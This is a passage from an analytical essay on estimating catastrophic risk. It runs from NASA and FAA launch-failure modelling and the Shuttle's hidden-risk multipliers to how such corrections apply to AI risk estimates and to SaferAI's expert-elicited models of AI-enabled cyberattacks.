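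Once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must also include its own flight record. In most cases, the FAA still expects operators to keep similar vehicles in the calculation, usually through a Bayesian update like the one above. It also suggests that after each failure, operators consider revising their method if the last two failures were fewer than 1/(1.5 × *P*) flights apart, where *P* is the predicted failure probability. For a vehicle with a predicted failure probability of 8%, this threshold is about eight flights.

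The check is crude because even if 8% is exactly right, there is a 49% chance that the next failure comes within eight flights. It works as a prompt to look again, as the FAA describes it, but it provides little evidence of whether the estimate was wrong.

### Building the estimate from parts

Engineers can also work from the bottom up, estimating how often each part fails and combining the results in a scenario tree. In its draft, the FAA accepts this approach if the overall estimate is consistent with flight history. It warns that a vehicle's real reliability is typically far below what its designers aimed for, at least until the vehicle is very mature.

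Some failure rates for parts come from testing and others from physics. To estimate whether a strut will break, engineers can compare the load it will carry with the load it can bear. Suppose its strength averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 8, and the load in flight averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6. If both follow a bell curve, the load exceeds the strength about once in 740 flights. If the average load turns out to be 80, the strut breaks about once in 44 flights. Underestimating the average load by 10 units therefore makes the estimated failure rate 17 times too low, even if the estimate of the strut's strength is correct.

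Engineers may also reuse parts with a long record, known as heritage parts. America's Delta rocket grew out of the Thor missile, which failed in five of its first ten launches. The designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and Delta failed in only one of its first five launches. Benjamin and colleagues think Thor's failures had exposed most of the surprises before Delta flew.

But a heritage part can change in ways that make its record less relevant. The heat shield on NASA's Orion capsule is made of Avcoat, which also protected the Apollo capsules. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that Orion's version is basically the same material made in a slightly different way, which made new risks possible.

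Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that failure rates for parts are not "constants of nature", because a valve's good record partly reflects the standards that people followed in making, testing and maintaining it. An analyst who uses that record for a new spacecraft assumes that its builders will be at least as careful. Youngblood and Dezfuli also warn that modelers tend to put in less effort once the estimated total looks low enough to satisfy the people who will judge it. This biases estimates downward, because one that is too high gets more scrutiny than one that is too low.

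Failure rates for parts can also miss the way a rocket fails. In 1997 a Titan IVB rocket with a Centaur upper stage launched Cassini, a Saturn probe that carried plutonium and so raised the same nuclear safety question as Galileo. Less than two years later, the same type of rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, trace the failure to an exponent that someone had entered in the flight software as zero instead of one. The people checking the software didn't understand it well enough to notice, the tests used default values instead of the ones for the flight, and launch staff who saw something odd didn't follow it up. Even a complete set of failure rates for the rocket's parts would not have covered these mistakes.

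Williams and colleagues therefore tried to predict failures from human causes. They reviewed 54 case studies of failures and other serious incidents, sorted the causes into a dozen categories, such as inadequate testing of the whole system, and had experts score a program on each. For the Titan IV with Centaur, the method gave a failure probability of 4.46%, against an actual rate of 6.67%. That is a good result for such a rough method, but it is only one test, on a program that had already ended. The scores for individual causes also differed significantly from what had happened, so the total may have been close partly by luck.

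### What happened to estimates for the Space Station

The International Space Station provides a rare chance to check failure rate estimates for many parts, because its crews have been replacing broken parts for years. *More Data Needed for Failure Rate Estimation, Validation, and Uncertainty Reduction* (Owens, Piontek and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original estimates were often wrong. Among parts whose estimates NASA has since updated, about 85% turned out to be more reliable than expected and 15% less reliable. In the life-support systems, 12% of parts now have estimated failure rates more than double the original figure.

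Most of these errors were on the safe side, and they mainly lead to carrying too many spares. Estimates for whole spacecraft can still be too low, as the Shuttle's official estimate was by a wide margin. Adding up pessimistic figures for parts can still understate the risk if the disaster comes from something that isn't on the list.

Bayesian updating should eventually correct a bad prior, but Owens and colleagues show how slow this can be. They simulated ten years of continuous testing on a part that fails every 2.5 years on average, replacing it whenever it broke, and it failed four times. They asked what an analyst would conclude from these results after starting with an estimate of one failure every 12.5 years, a rate five times too low.

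The answer depends on how the analyst turns that single number into a prior distribution. A common method in space engineering gives every part the same relative uncertainty. With the usual settings, the prior in this case is about equivalent to having watched the part for 12 years and seen one failure. Adding the four failures from a decade of testing gives five failures in 22 years, or one every 4.4 years. This estimated failure rate is still 44% too low, and the true rate lies outside the analyst's 80% interval. The distribution is also the narrowest of the cases tried, so the analyst would be unusually confident in a wrong estimate.

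A prior that is five times too high distorts the final estimate much less, leaving it only 18% too high. Such a prior counts as about one failure in half a year, which ten years of testing easily outweigh. The method therefore corrects pessimistic priors faster than optimistic ones, although the reverse would be safer. Giving every prior the same absolute variance reverses the problem. The optimistic estimate ends up only 4% too low, but the pessimistic one is still more than three times the true rate. Owens and colleagues recommend testing more copies of each part at once, since ten copies running for a year provide as much operating time as one copy running for ten years.

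### Artemis II and Starliner

NASA recently flew the Artemis II crew around the Moon without publishing an overall probability that they would survive. The mission's rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), had flown only once before. The Orion capsule on that flight lacked a complete life-support system, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026).

At a briefing on March 12, 2026, reporters asked NASA for the probability of losing the Artemis II crew. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II's Launch Around The Moon* (2026) reports that NASA had estimates for components, subsystems and systems, but managers said they had too little data for a realistic figure for the whole vehicle. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said they were being "really careful" not to give such numbers. KRDO reported that he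 also doubted whether people understood what the numbers meant in reality. NASA had been less reluctant in 2022, when it put the chance of losing Orion on the uncrewed Artemis I flight at 1 in 125.

The agency still had a limit on acceptable risk, which its inspector general had just reported as a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew on an Artemis mission to the Moon's surface, including 1 in 40 for the lunar operations. For comparison, Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives odds of 1 in 10 for Apollo crews and an actual rate of 1 in 70 for the Shuttle.

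Flight data alone could not have shown that SLS met a limit like that. A rocket needs 37 successes in a row to bring its estimated failure probability down to 1 in 30 if the estimate starts from the early-launch record and counts that record as only five launches, and 555 if it gives the record full weight. These figures don't quite fit SLS, which inherited much of its hardware from the Shuttle and carries an escape system that might save the crew if the rocket fails. But any adjustment for those advantages would have to come from judgment or from models of the parts, since SLS had flown only once.

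NASA instead decided whether to fly by reviewing specific problems. Engineers had replaced a faulty seal that disrupted the flow of helium in the upper stage, and they had fixed hydrogen leaks found in a fueling rehearsal. The route would also bring the capsule back to Earth even if its engines didn't perform as planned. After a day-and-a-half review, mission leaders and the crew agreed unanimously to go ahead, provided the remaining work was finished (KWBU, 2026).

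This is a reasonable way to decide when the total is so uncertain, and it resembles what Youngblood and Dezfuli recommend, which is to judge a safety case that sets out all the evidence and its limits. But they would include a risk model in that case, and a list of solved problems can't replace one because it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is closer to 1 in 30 or 1 in 300.

Artemis II launched on April 1 and returned safely, and NASA (2026) confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. The heat shield data are useful because engineers can compare them with detailed predictions. The safe return by itself is very weak evidence about the overall risk, since a mission with a 1 in 30 chance of disaster succeeds 97% of the time.

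In 2024, NASA had to make a similar decision about Boeing's Starliner capsule while two astronauts were already in orbit. The propulsion system had problems during the capsule's first crewed flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* recounts that engineers studied the flight data and ran ground tests, and a planned stay of 8 to 14 days became a 93-day flight. NASA then brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Because the astronauts had another way home, NASA didn't need to settle exactly how likely Starliner was to fail with people aboard.

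An independent investigation, which NASA released in early 2026, found problems that began long before the flight. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists three root causes. First, NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to know the spacecraft well enough to certify it. Second, the propulsion design let hardware operate outside the limits for which engineers had qualified it, so earlier tests were a poor guide to how it would behave. Third, NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced how it judged Starliner's risks.

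That last finding resembles the Shuttle estimates of the early 1980s, when NASA had the booster record but chose a more convenient number. In a letter quoted in The Space Review, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had created risks that people did not fully understand when weighing their decisions.

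## Allowing for failures the model leaves out

A risk model includes only the failures its makers thought of, at the probabilities they assigned. NASA calls the remaining risk *unknown and underappreciated risk*. A failure is unknown if nobody thought to include it, and underappreciated if people know about it but underestimate its risk. Both Shuttle disasters came from underappreciated failures. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold. Before Columbia, which broke up on reentry in 2003, they knew that foam falling off the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues blame poor testing of the models that predicted foam damage, and overconfidence after earlier successes. They wanted to estimate how large such risks usually are so that an agency could allow for them before a first flight.

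### Rerunning the Shuttle's risk model

By the end of the Shuttle program, NASA had a thorough PRA of the vehicle, to which almost 200 people had contributed. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 85 per flight for the Shuttle as it was then. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used the late-program model to estimate, with hindsight, how dangerous earlier flights had been. Hamlin set the design back to what it had been at each milestone but kept everything NASA had learned in 30 years of flying.

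The full model gives a 1 in 12 chance of disaster on the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues removed what the two accidents had taught by lowering two of the model's entries to the values for the late, repaired Shuttle: about 1 in 940 for debris striking the heat shield during ascent, and about 1 in 1,500 for a booster failure. This reduced the total to 1 in 42. By this estimate, the actual risk of the first flight was about 3.5 times what a careful PRA would have shown. The ratio was about 5 before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about 3 before the 87th.

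The press gave a different figure for the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a Florida Today story about an internal NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The 1 in 12 figure is better supported for the first flight. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites it from Hamlin's paper, which came out seven months after the newspaper story. The first four flights had ejection seats, which could make the first flight safer than the fifth but can't explain a figure of 1 in 9 for all nine.

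In the same story, Shuttle program manager John Shannon said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". It may be true that no one could have known the risk was 1 in 12. But Weatherwax's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was close to the 1 in 42 that Benjamin and colleagues got by removing the accidents, and tripling Weatherwax's estimate would have given about 1 in 12.

The factor of 5 is less certain than it looks. If the newspaper's risk estimates are correct, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and the chance of completing the first 24 without a loss was about 7%. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew how Challenger and Columbia were lost may have overestimated the risk of those two scenarios for the early flights. If the risk before flight 25 was 1 in 25 per flight, the ratio falls to about 2.

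There is also an error in the other direction, because a 2010 model with two lessons removed still reflects decades of flying in all its other entries. Analysts in 1981 would have had to guess at those entries too, and might have left some out.

### Rockets and reactors

For older rockets there was usually no PRA to rerun, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated both kinds of risk from the launch records. They measured early failure rates by counting how many launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas took 19, a failure rate of 53%. After the early problems were gone, a lower, slowly falling failure rate remained. In effect, they treated this rate as the known risk and extended it back to the first launch. For the Soviet rockets Soyuz and Molniya, counted as one family, the fitted curves start at 72% for all risks and about 7% for known risks.

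| System | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | About 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 87 | About 3 |
| Atlas | About 3 |
| Delta | About 1 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | Up to about 6 |
| US Army equipment | Up to about 3 |

These ratios measure different things. The Shuttle figures compare two versions of a model, while the rocket figures compare early launches with later ones. For the last two rows, Benjamin and colleagues halved the ratio of early to mature failure rates, assuming that better technology explained a factor of two.

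Only the reactor row compares a published forecast with what happened. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (years of operating one reactor). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000, which gives the upper figure of 10.

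With only three accidents, and with the prediction held fixed, a 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to 10. The higher figure also depends on stopping the count soon after the second accident, which makes almost any record look worse. The study was about American reactors, but two of the three accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan.

The reactor record does support the idea that the missing risk came from scenarios the study left out. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, and one such accident in 15,000 years of reactor operation is close to the study's prediction. The study had omitted the sequence of events behind Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl did things that no risk analysis of the time covered.

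### How fast the missing risk disappears

Benjamin and colleagues fitted the same curve to the early total risk of all four launch systems. The risk after *n* flights is the starting risk times e^(−0.018*n*), so it halves about every 40 flights. After 125 flights, when they consider a system mature, about a tenth of the original risk is left. They think the rate was similar for all four systems because every program had a policy of fixing the cause of each failure as soon as it was discovered.

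The curve is too smooth for the Shuttle. It implies that the risk fell by more than a third over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over that period. The risk then fell in steps, with the big improvements following events such as Challenger and Columbia. It also rose in the 1990s, when a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more foam came off. By the later estimate, this raised the total risk by about 80%.

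So the risk fell when something went wrong, investigators found out why, and the program survived long enough to change the design. Flying doesn't reduce risk by itself. NASA learned little about the O-rings from twenty-four successful flights, which may have done harm by making people confident.

### Causes and recommended margins

Benjamin and colleagues reviewed the accident literature to find out why some programs have more hidden risk than others. Two reasons are new technology and old designs stretched beyond what their engineers understand. Complexity is another, because a fault in one subsystem can spread to others that share its pipes or sit next to it. They also blame managers who put cost or schedule ahead of safety, hierarchies in which bad news doesn't travel upwards, and weak oversight of work split between organizations. For example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999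 because one team used metric units and another used imperial.

They single out schedule pressure, which investigators of both Shuttle accidents mentioned. One method for estimating human error multiplies the chance of a mistake by up to five when people are always short of time.

One sentence in their paper mixes up two of the rockets, saying that Atlas, which was designed from scratch, was at first more reliable than Delta, which grew out of the Thor missile. Their own data show the opposite. Ten of the first 19 Atlas launches failed, while NASA (2014), in a handbook by several of the same people, reports that Delta failed on its first flight and then succeeded 22 times in a row. The argument about new technology depends on Delta being more reliable, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

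Their recommendations turn these causes into multipliers:

| Multiply modeled risk by | For a system with | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, and a risk that has leveled off | All four launch systems when mature |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 3 | New technology and moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule as important as safety; or significant time pressure, but with safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle, had its late improvements been in place |
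| About 5 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | The Shuttle; reactors |
| Up to 10 | New technology well beyond what designers understand, extreme time pressure, safety clearly second | Soyuz and Molniya |

An agency uses the multiplier to set a stricter target. If it will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a vehicle and the multiplier is 5, the risk estimated in the PRA must be no more than 1 in 500. Engineers already left margins for a spacecraft's mass and budget, but had not previously been required to leave one for the probability of losing it. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel asked for such a margin, warning that the real risk of SLS and Orion could be significantly higher than the "advertised" risk, especially on early flights.

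Benjamin and colleagues argue for multiplying the modeled risk, rather than adding a fixed amount to it, because good safety work reduces the risk from both the failures in the model and those it leaves out. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped to catch damage from micrometeoroids. This reasoning applies only to broad fixes, since a new seal for one joint does nothing to prevent failures nobody has thought of.

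The evidence for using multipliers is stronger than the evidence for their sizes. Four launch systems are too few to separate the effects of half a dozen causes, and Benjamin and colleagues already knew how often each program's rockets had failed when they described its management. They also recommend doubling the risk of a system like Delta, although they found that Delta's total and known risks were about equal. NASA presents the numbers as an illustration of "a method and manner of thinking" and accepts that other interpretations of the data may be equally valid.

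Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also report that new rockets have failed much more often in early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted. They attribute this to the models describing a mature vehicle whose early faults have already been eliminated.

### People don't miss the missing branches

A multiplier comes from outside the model. The alternative is to include a branch in the model for "all other" causes, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, and ask experts how likely that branch is. This works only if experts can tell roughly how much the other branches leave out.

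Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault trees* (1978). They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. These groups should have added the share of the missing branches to "all other", since leaving a cause off the diagram doesn't make it less common.

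| Tree shown | Share that belonged in "all other" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | | 8% |
| Without starter, ignition and vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

The middle column adds up what the first group gave to the missing branches and to "all other". People who saw the shortened trees noticed only a small part of the loss and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did not do much better. People also gave a branch more weight when it was shown as two branches.

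In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of causes outside the diagram, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included what matters. They found that the first problem broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that confusion about branches sometimes makes it worse.

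People failed to notice that a flat battery was missing from the tree, even though everyone who drives has heard of one. Experts who receive a finished tree of AI catastrophe have a harder task, because they have to judge how much it leaves out when the missing causes may be unknown to everybody. Analysts could at least have experts write down their own causes before showing them the tree. That would help with branches that some expert could have named, but not with the others.

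### When the argument itself may be wrong

Missing branches are one way for a calculation to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the more general possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is unsound. They were writing about very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The probability of a disaster is then

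P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, so it makes up nearly all the risk, and a more precise calculation would barely change the total. A better way to lower the estimate is to find a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed.

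Even very good physicists make such mistakes. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded about 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 4 to 8 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

The formula also shows that a multiplier can't correct an estimate with no sound model behind it. The Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 was such an estimate, not the output of a sound model with a few branches missing. Even the largest multiplier in NASA's table would have raised it only to 1 in 10,000, which is still about 800 times too low for the first flight.

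For larger estimates, the correction is milder and can go either way. Suppose a model of AI risk gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and there is a 20% chance that the model's structure is wrong. If the risk in that case is 15%, the combined estimate is 7%. If it is 1%, the combined estimate is 4.2%. Doubts about the argument push a one-in-a-billion estimate up because it is already close to zero, while a 5% estimate is high enough to fall as well as rise.

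### Correcting an estimate of AI risk

NASA's multipliers are meant for small probabilities, and estimates of AI catastrophe are often not small. Multiplying by 5 turns a 2% risk into 10%, but it turns a 30% risk into 150%, which is more than any probability can be.

One fix is to multiply the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 30% chance has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by five gives 2.14, which is a probability of 2.14/3.14, or 68%. Another fix is to treat the missing risk as four more independent dangers, each as large as the modeled one. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of catastrophe.

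| Modeled risk | Multiplied by 5 | Odds multiplied by 5 | Five independent dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 5% | 25% | 21% | 23% |
| 30% | 150% | 68% | 83% |

The methods give similar results when the risk is small and diverge as it grows. The spaceflight data don't favor any of them at a risk of 30%, because NASA never calibrated the factor at that level. Applying the factor to the odds has the practical advantage of never producing a probability above 100%.

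The choice of factor matters more than the method. Multiplying the odds of a 5% risk by Delta's factor of 2 raises it to about 10%, while Soyuz's factor of 10 raises it to 34%. Carlsmith's allowance for scenarios outside his six premises at most roughly doubled his estimate, which treats AI like Delta, a rocket that engineers assembled from proven parts under little pressure. Given the conditions in the table, a factor of 5 or 10 looks easier to defend than 2, because companies are racing to scale up a technology they don't fully understand.

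But under NASA's rules, none of the rows applies to AI. Benjamin and colleagues limit their multipliers to models whose known risks are consistent with full PRAs of similar systems that have a long operating record, and they exclude models of limited scope. No AI system capable of causing a catastrophe has such a record, so anyone who uses the multiplier of 5 for AI is applying it outside its stated range.

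Adding an allowance for unlisted failures can also count the same risk twice. A PRA of a rocket lists specific faults, such as a cracked turbine wheel, so an unlisted fault adds to the total. But a step in an AI tree may be as broad as "containment fails", and an expert who gives it 40% has probably already included ways of failing that nobody has named. AI trees can also leave out protective steps. If a catastrophe needs seven things to happen and the tree lists only six, the estimate is too high. A rocket is supposed to work unless something breaks, so omissions from its model mostly make the estimate too low. For AI the net effect of omissions is less clear, and I expect it to depend on how finely the tree divides its steps.

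The decline in hidden risk is the hardest part to apply to AI. Every ratio in NASA's table comes from a program that had accidents, found the causes and kept flying. Even after losing Challenger and Columbia, NASA still had engineers, a budget and other Shuttles. If people can't recover from an AI system's first failure, there will be no later use in which a repair could lower the risk, and nobody will be in a position to work out the ratio.

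Smaller failures could partly serve that purpose, provided that developers find the causes and their fixes protect against more than the one fault. It is unclear what would count as a flight for AI, though. The halving every 40 flights describes vehicles that stayed much the same between repairs. If each new AI model differs enough to count as a new vehicle, the count goes back towards zero with every release, and the multiplier stays near its starting value.

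## AI risk models filled in with expert estimates

In late 2025 the research organization SaferAI published a set of AI risk models that assign a number to every step. Murray and colleagues describe the six-stage method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI started with cyberattacks because AI is already making them worse and their damage can be measured in dollars.

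### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

The first stage is to choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack, and Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations from standard lists of each. SaferAI kept those that were realistic, had often happened before and seemed likely to become easier with AI. The nine chosen range from a lone amateur diverting invoice payments to a state stealing weapons designs. These criteria favor familiar crimes, so an AI agent attacking a new kind of target in a new way would probably be left out, though Murray and colleagues think such cases are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

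In the second stage, the modelers split each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The modelers keep the first two factors separate because AI could draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of succeeding at each step of an attack. SaferAI takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. They leave out a step if an attack could succeed without it or if another step already covers the same failure.

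Adding steps doesn't always improve a model. Narrower steps are easier to match with evidence, but Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a step forces the modeler to name particular routes and so miss others. Experts may also picture a different mechanism for each small step, in which case the product of their estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

### A baseline for one ransomware scenario

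The third stage is to estimate the harm without AI. In SaferAI's fullest example, a criminal group of about ten people steals data from a smaller company with 75 to 250 employees, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

| Factor, without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
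| Probability that an attempt succeeds | | 0.064 | |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year worldwide.

SaferAI reached the figure of ten groups by applying a series of fractions to a starting count of about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from its makers. It assumed that about 200 of them were the right size, that 80 of those went after companies like this one, that 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and that about ten of those got in by the route in the scenario. Some of these fractions come from industry surveys and others are guesses. The sources for the step from 80 to 32 were so unclear that the modelers used the only directly usable figure they had found.

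They estimated 150 attempts a year from the group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to capacity. But with a 0.064 chance of success, 200 attempts produce about 13 successful attacks a year, so the published factors don't match the figure of about 35 used in the estimate from past successes.

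The success probability covers 11 of the 14 objectives, and SaferAI treats two of those 11 as practically certain. The probabilities of the other nine multiply to 6.4%, so they average about 74%. If each were five percentage points higher, the product would be nearly 12%. Small errors in the same direction can therefore almost double the result.

As a check, the modelers scaled up the ransom income in this scenario to cover everyone they believed was carrying out ransom attacks. They got about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This suggests the order of magnitude is right, but the check can't detect errors that cancel out, such as underestimating the number of attempts while overestimating their chance of success.

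Murray and colleagues also tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert. They gave the expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. More reviews should include falsified estimates, since this tested only one reviewer.

### Linking benchmark results to crime

The next two stages add AI. The modelers needed a measure of AI systems that experts could connect to each factor, so they chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

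SaferAI ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five. For each one, it asked experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve that task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. The experts then estimated a factor in the risk model, such as the number of attempts per year, assuming the criminals had full use of that system. The five estimates trace a curve from benchmark performance to that factor. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

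Some of the links to benchmarks are weak. SaferAI ties the size of ransom payments to Cybench because performance on Cybench's cryptography puzzles may indicate how well criminals can encrypt data, but it concedes that payments may have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people. The curve also stops at the hardest task, so it can't distinguish a system that can barely do that task from a far stronger one.

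The published results use three points on the curve: no AI, the "state of the art", and a "saturated" level at which AI solves the hardest tasks. The "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Estimating today's risk requires moving along the curve from there, to levels where the experts were less sure of their answers.

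For simplicity, the models assume that criminals can get around any safeguards on the AI system and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

### The Delphi method and IDEA

SaferAI got the curves by using a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read the same briefing and answer separately, giving reasons. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of where they disagree and the outliers' reasons. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group. Convergence doesn't prove that the answers have become more accurate.

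SaferAI's variant is called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers and make a second estimate alone. The analyst combines these estimates, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. For each quantity, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Two experts may both answer "0.35 to 0.80", but if one is 60% confident and the other 95%, they hold different beliefs. The analyst uses these confidence levels to convert both answers to comparable percentiles. Letting experts set their own confidence is also meant to reduce overconfidence.

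Filling in a risk model with expert estimates takes weeks or months, and SaferAI did it for only one of its nine scenarios, which involves ransomware. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, which meant 200 numbers per round and 400 over two rounds, plus written reasons. SaferAI had already shortened the list by skipping steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

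Other fields have put more resources into expert elicitation. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used several hundred experts over several years for a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants.

SaferAI's published method has the structure of the older methods, but it doesn't score the experts on questions with known answers, which is the central test in Cooke's method. The experts did some simple calibration exercises as practice, and the final calculation weights all nine equally. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) ran the discussion.

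The team measured whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures deference to the group rather than accuracy, since an expert who was confidently right when eight colleagues were wrong would score badly. Some answers also appear to be mistakes. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it, and another expert gave the same answer at all five capability levels.

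### From nine experts to one distribution

In the last stage, the modelers fit a curve to each answer, using a beta distribution for probabilities. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 0.60, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.35 and 0.80. Beta(7, 5) matches all three numbers almost exactly. Its peak is at 0.60, but its mean is 0.58 because the range extends further below 0.60 than above it.

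For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution. This is a beta distribution stretched between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, with its peak at the best guess *m* and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It repeats this process many times. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the error of averaging experts step by step, but the draws for one expert's factors are still independent, so the method misses links between factors. For example, Murray and colleagues note that more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often.

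The simulation can give a very different total from the product of the best guesses. Using the percentiles in the ransomware table as the limits *a* and *b* gives a mean of 13.5 groups rather than 10, 229 attempts rather than 200, and damage of about $918,000. With the success probability still at 0.064, the yearly harm is about $180 million instead of $102 million. The total is higher, even with the same best guesses, because the high ends of the ranges are further from the best guesses than the low ends are. The true limits lie outside these percentiles, so using them would raise the mean again.

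The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly harm. It doesn't show how much harm might vary from year to year, so it can't give the probability of a single disastrous year. The average may be enough for ordinary ransomware, but assessing catastrophic risk requires estimating rare extremes, which SaferAI recommends modeling separately.

### What the cyber models suggest

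For the ransomware scenario, the human panel expected AI to increase the harm, and to increase it further as AI systems solved harder tasks. Their uncertainty grew too. A minority of very high estimates pulled the mean of their distribution above the middle half of the values.

SaferAI used language models as simulated experts to fill in the other eight scenarios. Across all nine, estimated harm was higher with state-of-the-art AI in seven and lower in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. In those two scenarios, the language models' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers. But the decreases are partly an artifact, because the answers also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups has a low estimate of 1, a best guess of 10 and a high estimate of 40, and an estimator replaces these with 5,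 10 and 15. By the PERT formula, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10, a drop of 26%, even though the best guess is the same.

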